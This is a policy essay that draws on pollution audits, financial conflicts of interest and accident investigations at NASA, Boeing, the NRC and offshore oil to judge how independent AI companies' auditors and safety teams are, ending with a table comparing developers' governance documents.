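These results support having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor. Even an auditor paid a neutral fixed fee has a reason to please a developer that decides whether to rehire them. Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord. If each company picks its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old one.

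A regulator or an independent fund could assign auditors instead. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client, as they would at an AI company. If an evaluator needed six weeks to learn a developer's systems, that would take about 12% of a one-year assignment and about 4% of a three-year one. There may not yet be enough qualified evaluators with no ties to the developer for random assignment to work.

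A second team could repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model. In Gujarat, where each report had a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who lied about ten plants would have had about an 89% chance of being checked on at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI auditor who wrote three false reports a year would have only a 49% chance, so AI audits would need to be checked more often.

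Repeat checks work for questions such as whether a model can complete a particular hacking task, but they help much less in deciding whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 1%. Gujarat's engineers could settle a dispute about dirty water by taking another sample, but catastrophic AI risk has no agreed measure. Two evaluators can disagree honestly about it, or agree because they both overlooked the same thing, and an accuracy bonus might only reward them for agreeing. Bias can also influence judgments most on questions like these, as in the accounting cases that the rules didn't settle.

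Developers should still disclose who pays their auditors, because a regulator or a large customer can use the information to demand a second opinion or refuse the product. But disclosure does little for members of the public, who can't avoid a catastrophe by refusing the product. Even an honest audit may change little unless someone acts on it, as the results for plants just over the limit showed.

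The experiments were also short, and the laboratory stakes were small. Church and Kuang's participants spent about 50 minutes and earned $22 on average, while an AI auditor could depend on one developer's contracts for years. That dependence could make the bias worse, though a professional also has a reputation to lose. Gujarat's reform lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

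## Statistical studies of separation in finance

Regulators and companies have separated stock analysts from bankers, auditors from consultants and risk officers from traders, at firms where people had careers and large bonuses at stake. Unlike the factories in Gujarat, these firms weren't assigned to the new arrangements at random, so the effects are hard to measure.

One difficulty is selection, since cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and lose 2% in a crisis, while the other half are reckless and lose 6%. Strong risk officers work at 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the reckless ones, and have no effect on losses. Banks with a strong officer would lose 2.8% on average and the others 5.2%, because most of the banks that appointed one were already cautious.

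The effect of separation is also hard to isolate because governments tend to reform an industry after a scandal, when they change several rules at once and everybody is more careful anyway.

### Stock analysts and their bankers

A large investment bank earns fees by helping companies sell shares. It also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. Companies prefer to hire a bank whose analysts praise them, so the bankers have a reason to pressure the analysts.

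US regulators alleged that this pressure had tainted research at the largest banks from about mid-1999 to mid-2001. They finalised the Global Settlement with ten banks on April 28, 2003, and two more joined later, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact*. The settlement barred banks from basing analysts' pay on investment banking revenue and from having analysts report to bankers. Compliance staff had to supervise many of the conversations between analysts and bankers. The banks also had to give customers research from independent firms, which customers could compare with the bank's own.

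Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, studied how analysts' recommendations changed after the settlement and related rules. Optimistic recommendations, such as "buy", became less common. Analysts whose employer had a banking relationship with a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to recommend it optimistically, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations.

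One drawback of the reforms was that recommendations became less informative overall. Optimistic ones became more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ones became less so. In a made-up example, an analyst covers 100 companies and privately thinks that 40 are good, 40 are average and 20 are poor. Before the reforms, the analyst rates the good companies and 30 of the average ones "buy", and the other 30 "hold". Two in three "hold" ratings therefore go to poor companies, and experienced investors know this. After the reforms, the analyst rates only the 40 good companies "buy", is willing to rate five of the poor ones "sell", and rates the other 55 "hold". Every "buy" now goes to a good company, but only 27% of "hold" ratings go to poor ones.

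The gain could outweigh the loss in this example, but it didn't in the real data. One reason may be that many brokerages replaced a five-grade scale with a three-grade one, so their analysts could no longer distinguish a favourite share from an ordinary "buy". An AI company's risk ratings could lose information in the same way if its evaluators had only three grades and hesitated to use the worst.

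Analysts later began labelling their favourite shares "top picks", which restored some of the lost detail but also some of the conflict of interest. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* finds that top picks were more likely to be shares in investment banking clients, yet were better investments than shares with an ordinary "buy". Institutions, unlike ordinary investors, could tell good top picks from bad ones.

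The fall in optimism is weak evidence for separation by itself, because other changes could also explain it. The bubble in technology shares had burst. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, notes that rules from the brokerage industry's own regulators covered every brokerage, not just the largest ones covered by the settlement. Those rules also made brokerages publish the percentages of their recommendations that were "buy", "hold" and "sell", which could have embarrassed them into using "buy" less. Regulation FD had also restricted private communication between analysts and company managers since 2000 (Chen and Palmon, 2022).

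The end of the extra optimism about banking clients is harder to attribute to a falling market or a new disclosure rule, because either should have affected analysts with and without a banking connection in roughly the same way. However, nobody can say how much of the effect came from the changes to pay, reporting or supervised contact.

It is less clear whether the original bias did much harm. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that the bias was especially strong in the late 1990s, but share prices and trading volumes suggested that the market was already discounting conflicted advice. In the laboratory experiments, people discounted biased advice too little. Both findings can be true, because professional investors have a large influence on share prices, and a market can price a share correctly while some amateurs are still being fooled.

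Separation also affected funding for analysts' research, which had come mainly from investment banking and commissions on trades. The commissions gave analysts a different reason to recommend buying. Wu, Wilson and Wu (2017) noted in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* that regulators had since relaxed parts of the settlement.

### Consulting for audit clients

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The Act bars an accounting firm from doing certain other work for a company it audits, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial software. The client's audit committee, made up of independent directors, must approve most other services in advance. The aim was to stop auditors from approving bad accounts to keep consulting contracts.

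Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, written more than a decade later, informally judged that this part of the system "seems to be working". Studies of whether consulting fees had harmed audits in the first place have given mixed results.

It is hard to tell whether consulting harms audits, partly because of selection. A company in the middle of a merger may buy a lot of advice and also have complicated accounts, so its accounts could contain more errors even if the advice did no harm. Consulting could also improve an audit by teaching the accounting firm how the client works. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they have to use signs such as later corrections to the accounts, which miss errors that nobody found.

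The Act doesn't provide a clean test either. It covered all listed companies, created a new regulator for auditors, and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. If accounts improved afterwards, any of these changes could have been responsible. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence that an auditor's income can distort an audit, even though its auditors checked smoke and waste water instead of company accounts.

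### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) reports that in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and that Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. That gave researchers four years in which the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

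Jiang and colleagues report that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

Comparing the agencies' ratings of the same bond controls for changes in the bond itself. Suppose that, on a scale where a higher number means a safer bond, S&P's average rating rose by 0.3 after the switch, from 12.0 to 12.3, while Moody's fell by 0.2, from 12.5 to 12.3. The fall at Moody's suggests that bonds had become slightly riskier, so the better estimate of the switch's effect is 0.5.

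S&P's ratings rose in 1974 only for bonds that involved a greater conflict of interest, either because S&P could expect larger fees from the issuer or because the bond was of lower quality. A general change in S&P's methods, unrelated to the switch, would probably have raised other ratings too. The study is therefore one of the stronger pieces of evidence here, though it covers one switch by one agency half a century ago.

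A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. Researchers would need to compare the ratings with later defaults to find out. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, concedes that issuers shop around for the highest rating and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business. But Lucas argues that removing this incentive would not by itself make ratings more accurate, because an agency also needs a reason to do the work well.

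Investors also have an interest in how bonds are rated, since an owner loses money if a bond's rating falls, while someone who hopes to buy it would like a lower price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which the client's position biased participants' ratings even though investors were paying. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny could counteract it.

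Charging investors is also a less reliable source of income, because one subscriber can share a rating with everyone else. An AI evaluator that sold its reports to a developer's customers would have the same problem. Large customers who had already built products on a model might also not welcome a bad report about it.

### How much standing a risk officer has

A bank's chief risk officer is the closest equivalent in finance to the head of safety at an AI company. Both work for the company whose risks they judge, usually in the second of the three lines, and both may have to oppose colleagues who bring in money.

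Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure how much standing these officers had. They studied 72 listed US banking groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used company filings to score each bank on six items for every year from 1994 to 2009.

| Item | What it records | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether anyone is responsible for risk across the whole bank | 80.6% |
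| Rank | Whether that person is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| High pay | Whether that person is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Relative pay | The officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| Board experience | Whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
| Board activity | Whether that committee meets more often than the average one | 43.9% |

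They combined the items into a single index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the score that best captures how the items vary together. They used relative pay as a sign of influence because they reasoned that a bank pays more to people who matter. But companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so many of the pay figures are estimates. For a risk officer outside the top five, Ellul and Yerramilli took the ratio for the fifth-best-paid executive and subtracted one percentage point.

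Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better shareholder returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11% less tail risk. High-scoring banks also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

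By 2008 every bank in the sample had someone counted as a risk officer, so any protection must have come from how much standing the officer and the committee had.

### Testing for selection

The crisis results could reflect cautious banks appointing strong risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this idea. Banks whose share prices fell the most during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade and didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did, so the experience apparently did little to change how they worked.

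To deal with this problem, the study compared each bank with itself in different years between 1995 and 2010, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as a cautious culture. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with 13% less tail risk the following year. For an average bank, that would mean a typical fall of 4.1% on a bad day instead of 4.7%.

Growing caution could still explain why a bank both promotes its risk officer and sells its riskiest assets. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for a cause of stronger risk functions that was unrelated to the bank's own preferences. They predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Banks with higher predicted scores again had less tail risk. This approach is reasonable, but the prediction depends mostly on the bank's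 size group, and size affects risk in many other ways. Controlling for size reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The index also can't show which protection to copy. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the officer's pay, while fewer bad loans and less tail risk were associated mainly with the committee. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a statistically significant effect on its own.

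None of the six items records whether the chief executive can dismiss the risk officer, or whether the officer can block a trade, so the study measures seniority more than independence. Its results also concern losses to shareholders, who benefit when a risk officer prevents them. An AI company's safety staff also have to protect outsiders, sometimes at the shareholders' expense, so they may find it harder to get support.

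### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides a better test of cause and effect. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already met these requirements and others had to change.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It first compared banks that the law had forced to change with banks that already complied. Gaining a committee made no difference to risk, and there was weak evidence that gaining a risk officer increased it. The paper then compared banks above each size threshold with banks below it and found no effect of either requirement. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan,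 Daniel and colleagues, 2024), reached the same overall conclusion.

Risk fell after Dodd-Frank passed, but the banks that had to appoint an officer didn't improve more than the others. The law also introduced stress tests and restricted banks' trading, so a simple before-and-after study might have credited the new officers with a decline that these changes could explain.

The study could have missed a modest benefit because only some of the 94 banks had to change. Its size comparisons also used wide bands, from $3 billion to $17 billion for committees and from $20 billion to $80 billion for risk officers. A bank with $80 billion may differ from one with $20 billion in ways other than its obligations. Neither comparison provides much evidence about the very largest banks.

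Balasubramanyan and colleagues also object that Ellul and Yerramilli defined a risk officer too broadly, for example by counting some chief credit officers. But the two studies are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the standing of risk staff, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked at whether a required post or committee existed. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because it has to may choose someone with little experience or give them little power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which bank shares did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board, while having a risk committee made no difference.

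In other research they cite, hiring a risk officer led banks to use more derivatives, contracts that can multiply gains and losses. The researchers attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks. A more favourable explanation is that a bank that understands its risks better may sensibly take more of them. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, argue that a risk committee can be valuable without reducing risk, and found that committees didn't reduce it on average.

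An AI company could behave the same way. A good safety team might make executives confident enough to release a more dangerous model, which would be reasonable only if the team's tests were reliable. On this evidence, a law that merely required AI companies to appoint a head of safety would probably achieve little. Giving that person seniority and access to the board looks more promising, although the evidence comes from banks that did so voluntarily.

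### A separate legal entity

British regulators went further and made the largest banking groups put ordinary banking in a separate company. Since January 1, 2019, a "ring-fenced" bank has held the deposits of households and small businesses, while another company in the group does the investment banking. The separation is meant to let depositors reach their money even if the investment bank fails. The rule originally applied to groups with more than £25 billion in these deposits, and the government later raised the threshold to £35 billion. The five groups that now have ring-fenced banks are Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

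An independent review led by Keith Skeoch concluded in 2022 that ring-fencing had made the big retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. But the reviewers had no similar banks without a ring-fence to compare them with, and Britain had also introduced stricter financial requirements and better ways to handle a failing bank since the crisis. The latest official review, HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), acknowledges that ring-fencing overlaps with these other reforms, and proposes letting the regulator drop ring-fencing rules where other requirements already serve the same purpose.

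Under ring-fencing, a growing company that needs a product the ring-fenced bank can't sell may have to move to the part of the group outside the ring-fence, where loans can cost more. The Treasury cites research showing that, from 2010 to 2019, deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than money raised in financial markets. On a £10 million loan, that difference would be £70,000 a year if the bank passed all of it on.

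The May 2026 review kept the ring-fence but proposed loosening it in several ways. Ring-fenced banks could do some business that is now prohibited, up to 10% of their risk-weighted assets for credit risk (roughly, their loans adjusted for how risky they are). The Treasury estimates that this could provide up to £80 billion of financing. Its *Ring Fencing Consultation* (2026) invited comments until September 8. The banking regulator also proposed removing the rules that limit how ring-fenced banks share services such as staff and technology with the rest of their groups, according to PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026). The government had already said it wanted reforms to support growth, so the review was not a neutral test of whether to loosen the ring-fence.

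If an AI company moved its safety staff into a separate entity, that entity would be harder to fund than a ring-fenced bank. The bank can fund itself because it has its own customers and cheap deposits. The safety entity would have nothing to sell and would depend on the developer for its budget, computing power and access to the models.

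## Accident investigations in spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power and oil

Unlike statistics on banks, accident investigations can often show how a safety team loses an argument, because investigators collect emails, recordings and interviews from the people involved.

### Columbia's safety staff

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

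Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. After Columbia's last launch, engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it. They used a computer model, but the foam was 400 times larger than the debris it was designed for. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) objected that managers had reversed the burden of proof, because they should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

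NASA's safety staff attended the key meetings but were largely silent. The Board attributed their silence to their dependence on the shuttle programme. The programme decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's centres, so the safety staff's jobs depended on the managers they were overseeing. One official at the Johnson Space Center worked for the programme, the centre and headquarters at once, and ran a pre-launch safety review that covered the official's own work.

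NASA's shuttle managers were short of time and money. NASA wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date, and the shuttle programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). NASA had listed 4,222 component failures that could destroy the shuttle and its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, which let the shuttle fly with parts that NASA couldn't redesign or replace. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

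Several reviewers had criticised NASA's safety office before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety work. NASA created the office without that authority and left most safety staff dependent on programme money. Congress's auditors criticised the funding in 1990, and a review team set up by NASA found in 1999 that the safety organisation wasn't independent enough. In 2002, a task force proposed that an independent safety group should hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

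Those warnings were not a product of hindsight. But they don't show that an independent office would have saved Columbia, since the office's staff might also have grown used to foam strikes.

### NASA's technical authority

The Board recommended a technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that each shuttle was ready to fly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

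NASA first gave these powers to individual experts called warrant holders, whom it paid from a central pool. In 2006, under a new administrator, it began moving the powers into its existing engineering departments. Programme managers still couldn't change safety requirements, and the two sides could take a dispute up to the administrator.

The separation later weakened in the organisation developing NASA's new moon rocket and crew capsule. *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the officials with technical authority over engineering and safety also managed budgets and schedules for the same work. The auditors said these officials were "grading their own homework" at a 2016 review, where they assessed areas they ran themselves.

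NASA replied that someone with no programme duties would know too little to be useful and could slow the work down. It also said that the technical side wrote these officials' performance reviews, and that anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal. These are good reasons to have a reviewer work alongside the team, but they don't justify having the reviewer also manage the team's budget. NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both acknowledged a conflict, but expressed great confidence in the people doing the jobs. That confidence may have been justified, but it wouldn't necessarily extend to their successors. NASA (2018) later decided to leave the general structure of technical authority, and its independent funding, unchanged.

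The system was severely tested in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster problems while carrying two astronauts to the space station. According to investigators' findings quoted by Roberto (2026) in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme pushed to bring the astronauts home in Starliner. The technical authorities felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored their advice. One interviewee compared opposing the plan to "pushing a rock uphill". More senior officials had to step in to get further analysis done.

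Starliner returned without its crew that September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March. NASA has since admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts influenced engineering decisions. NASA still handled this better than it did in 2003, because the objections reached people who could act on them and it chose the more cautious option. But the technical authorities needed help from more senior officials to get a proper hearing.

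They also need enough staff to do their own analysis. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, NASA's safety panel warned that budget cuts would leave the agency with its smallest workforce since 1960.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers to do part of the work. Boeing selects employees, called unit members, who check whether a design or an aircraft meets the FAA's rules and, if it does, approve it on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises them and keeps some decisions for itself. Unit members know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

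Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report. The FAA had delegated certification work to Boeing, but that was only part of the problem. Boeing also hadn't made clear to the FAA how powerful MCAS had become during development.

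Boeing had evidence of pressure on unit members before the crashes. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Another finding was that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, so formal complaints would probably understate the problem. The survey can't show whether pressure changed any approval. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020).

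Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve new unit members at makers of large airliners, and the law bars supervisors at those companies from harassing unit members or interfering with their work. It also restricts what the FAA can delegate when a design has new safety-critical features. Another provision requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks across the company.

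The law also set up an expert panel, whose February 2024 report contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations, according to the FAA. Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who goes on furlough, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). Employees also doubted that the safety reforms would last, The Air Current reported.

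A month before the panel reported, a door panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory, according to Fortune (2024). This was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about whether delegated design approval had improved.

According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. In the *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), Boeing's safety chief expressed confidence that the company was on the right path. If someone outside Boeing repeated the 2016 survey, the results would be better evidence.

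### Nuclear power after the split

Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and decided whether the plants were safe. Critics argued that promoting nuclear power was corrupting the commission's safety decisions. In 1974, Congress passed a law that abolished the commission and split its work between two agencies. Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing and inspection went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

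The NRC's first staff came largely from the old commission. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

A clearer example came in 2001, when NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year and inspect it for cracks. The owner wanted to wait for a refuelling stop in the spring, and the NRC agreed to a shutdown in mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely to limit the owner's costs, although the NRC's chairman disputed this.

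So the NRC still gave weight to a company's finances more than 25 years after Congress had taken away nuclear regulators' duty to promote the industry. Companies still supplied much of the agency's technical information, and their fees covered most of its budget.

An overcautious regulator can do harm too, since people die from air pollution when utilities burn coal instead of using nuclear power. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to update its mission so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. These changes could reduce pointless delays, but they also bring back some of the pressure that the 1974 law was meant to remove.

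### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, leased seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue, which came to billions of dollars a year. It also enforced safety rules on the rigs.

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. A presidential commission found that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had put revenue ahead of safety and lacked money and expertise. By October 2011, the Department of the Interior had divided the agency's leasing, revenue and safety work among three separate bodies.

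The commission had recommended a safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term, to protect technical decisions from politics. But the new safety bureau's director had no fixed term and reported to the same assistant secretary as the head of the leasing bureau. The US AI testing centre has a similar weakness, because its directors also have no fixed term.

Congress's auditors found in 2016 that restructuring the safety bureau hadn't fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement, and that its investigators were still using procedures from before the disaster. In 2017 the auditors called for stronger commitment from the bureau's leaders. Separation had removed one reason to neglect safety, but the bureau still had to train inspectors and write better procedures.

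Disasters as large as Deepwater Horizon, like biological attacks, are too rare for the accident record to show whether the split made drilling safer.

### The navy's submarine safety programme

The most encouraging case is SUBSAFE, a safety program the US Navy began two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. It covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface in an emergency.

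SUBSAFE divides power among three authorities. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements, and a safety and quality authority checks that the submarine meets them. The programme manager can't relax a requirement without approval from the other two. One reason the U.S. Navy gives in its slides for spending so much on checking is that "the pressures of cost and schedule are great". Shipyards, the government's local overseers and headquarters all carry out checks, and everyone from new workers to admirals takes yearly training.

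From the start of World War I to 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, according to NAVSEA, the command responsible for building and maintaining its ships. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 20 in the 60 years after 1963.

That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the 16 were primitive boats from early in the century. From the end of World War II to 1963, the navy lost only three submarines in accidents, a rate that would mean about ten losses over 60 years. The fall from ten to one is still large, but better sonar, designs and training could account for some of it. Britain's navy hasn't lost a submarine at sea since 1951, 12 years before SUBSAFE began, though its fleet is smaller.

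The record also counts only sinkings, so it leaves out USS Miami, which the navy scrapped because of damage from a fire that a shipyard worker started in 2012. SUBSAFE was never designed to prevent such fires.

The navy's nuclear reactor programme complicates the argument for separation. The Board counted more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and NASA (2003) found that the programme had built safety so thoroughly into ordinary work that it didn't need a separate safety office. Its engineers had other protections, because critical decisions needed the agreement of the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager, and the director served for at least eight years. An AI company could copy those rules without creating a separate safety office.

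The navy's technical standards would be harder to copy. An inspector can compare a weld with a written requirement, and NASA (2002) listed clear, achievable requirements with few waivers among the programme's main strengths. AI developers don't yet have equally clear requirements for a safe model, so an independent checker would have to rely more on judgement.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, someone had the formal power to stop unsafe work.

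| Who judged safety | Who they answered to | Who paid for them | Could they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle safety staff in 2003 | NASA's centres and the shuttle programme | The shuttle programme | Not independently |
| Boeing's unit members | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Five commissioners whom the president appoints | Mostly the companies it regulates | Yes |
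| Offshore safety bureau | The Department of the Interior | Congress and fees from oil companies | Yes |
| SUBSAFE's technical and safety authorities | The navy, outside the submarine programme | The navy, outside the programme manager's control | Yes, by refusing certification |

The NRC had the power to close Davis-Besse on time, and Boeing's unit members had the power to refuse to approve a design. But the NRC would have had to fight the plant's owner, and a unit member might have missed out on a pay rise. SUBSAFE makes refusal easier, because a submarine needs certification before it can operate without restrictions. An inspector who isn't satisfied can withhold approval, whereas Columbia's engineers had to persuade managers to change a plan.

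The reforms also tended to be weaker than what investigators had recommended. NASA's 1986 safety office lacked direct authority, and the offshore safety director had no fixed term. Both omissions left power with the people who already had it. An AI company that adopts one of the proposals for internal audit could have the same result if it appoints an auditor without a protected budget.

### Why disasters are a biased sample

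Investigators usually study organisations that have had an accident, which can make weak separation look more dangerous than it is. Imagine 1,000 hazardous projects, 800 of which have safety staff who depend on the project for money. If every project has a 1% chance of disaster, we would expect ten disasters, eight of them at projects with dependent safety staff. Investigators would therefore find dependent staff in most of the disasters they studied, even though the dependence made no difference.

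If dependence instead doubles the risk to 2%, the expected number of disasters rises to 18, and 16 of them (89%) involve dependent staff, compared with 80% before. Dependence causes eight of the 18 disasters, but nobody could reliably tell 89% from 80% by studying a handful of accidents. Investigators would need to know how common dependent staff are among projects that went well. For example, the shuttle flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents with much the same safety organisation.

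Investigators also look harder for problems after a disaster. The Columbia board investigated for seven months, and a similar search of almost any large organisation would probably turn up ignored warnings and confused lines of authority.

The Board praised the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks the US Air Force's rockets before launch, and cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches it had checked, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. But the Air Force may also have taken other precautions, such as buying more proven rockets and paying for more testing, just as cautious banks that appointed strong risk officers may have done more to limit risk. The difference in failure rates may therefore not be due to the checks alone.

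Routine audits and investigations of near misses avoid part of this bias. The 2017 audit of NASA didn't need a crash to find that officials were reviewing their own work, and Starliner's flight was investigated even though everyone survived. AI companies could go further and have outsiders investigate a few randomly chosen releases each year as thoroughly as they would investigate a disaster. If ignored warnings were as common in releases that went well as in those that went badly, they would be a poor explanation for the failures.

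## Safety structures in AI companies' governing documents

Before an accident, outsiders mostly have to judge a company's safety structure from its governing documents, such as charters, safety frameworks and agreements with regulators. Investigators can read emails and interview staff after an accident has happened.

The table compares five developers. "Undisclosed" means the company's safety framework and main public governance documents do not specify the point. The entries for Anthropic's officer, Google DeepMind and xAI (now part of SpaceX) come from those companies' 2025 frameworks.

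| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceX's xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges risk | A staff advisory group and a nonprofit board committee | Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies | Senior managers, through a central review | Designated risk owners |
| Reporting line | Group to the chief executive, committee to the nonprofit's board | Officer tells the board about serious breaches, otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
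| Appointment | Chief executive picks the group | Undisclosed for the officer, but a trust can elect most directors | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Removal | One-year terms for the group, undisclosed for the committee | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Pay | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Budget | Nonprofit's board has the last word on what it needs from the company | Officer oversees resources, amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
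| Information | Committee chair attends the company's board meetings | Officer reviews test results and safeguards | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Veto | Committee can halt a release, group can't | Officer approves releases with the chief executive | Governance bodies must accept the safety case | Senior managers decide | Undisclosed |

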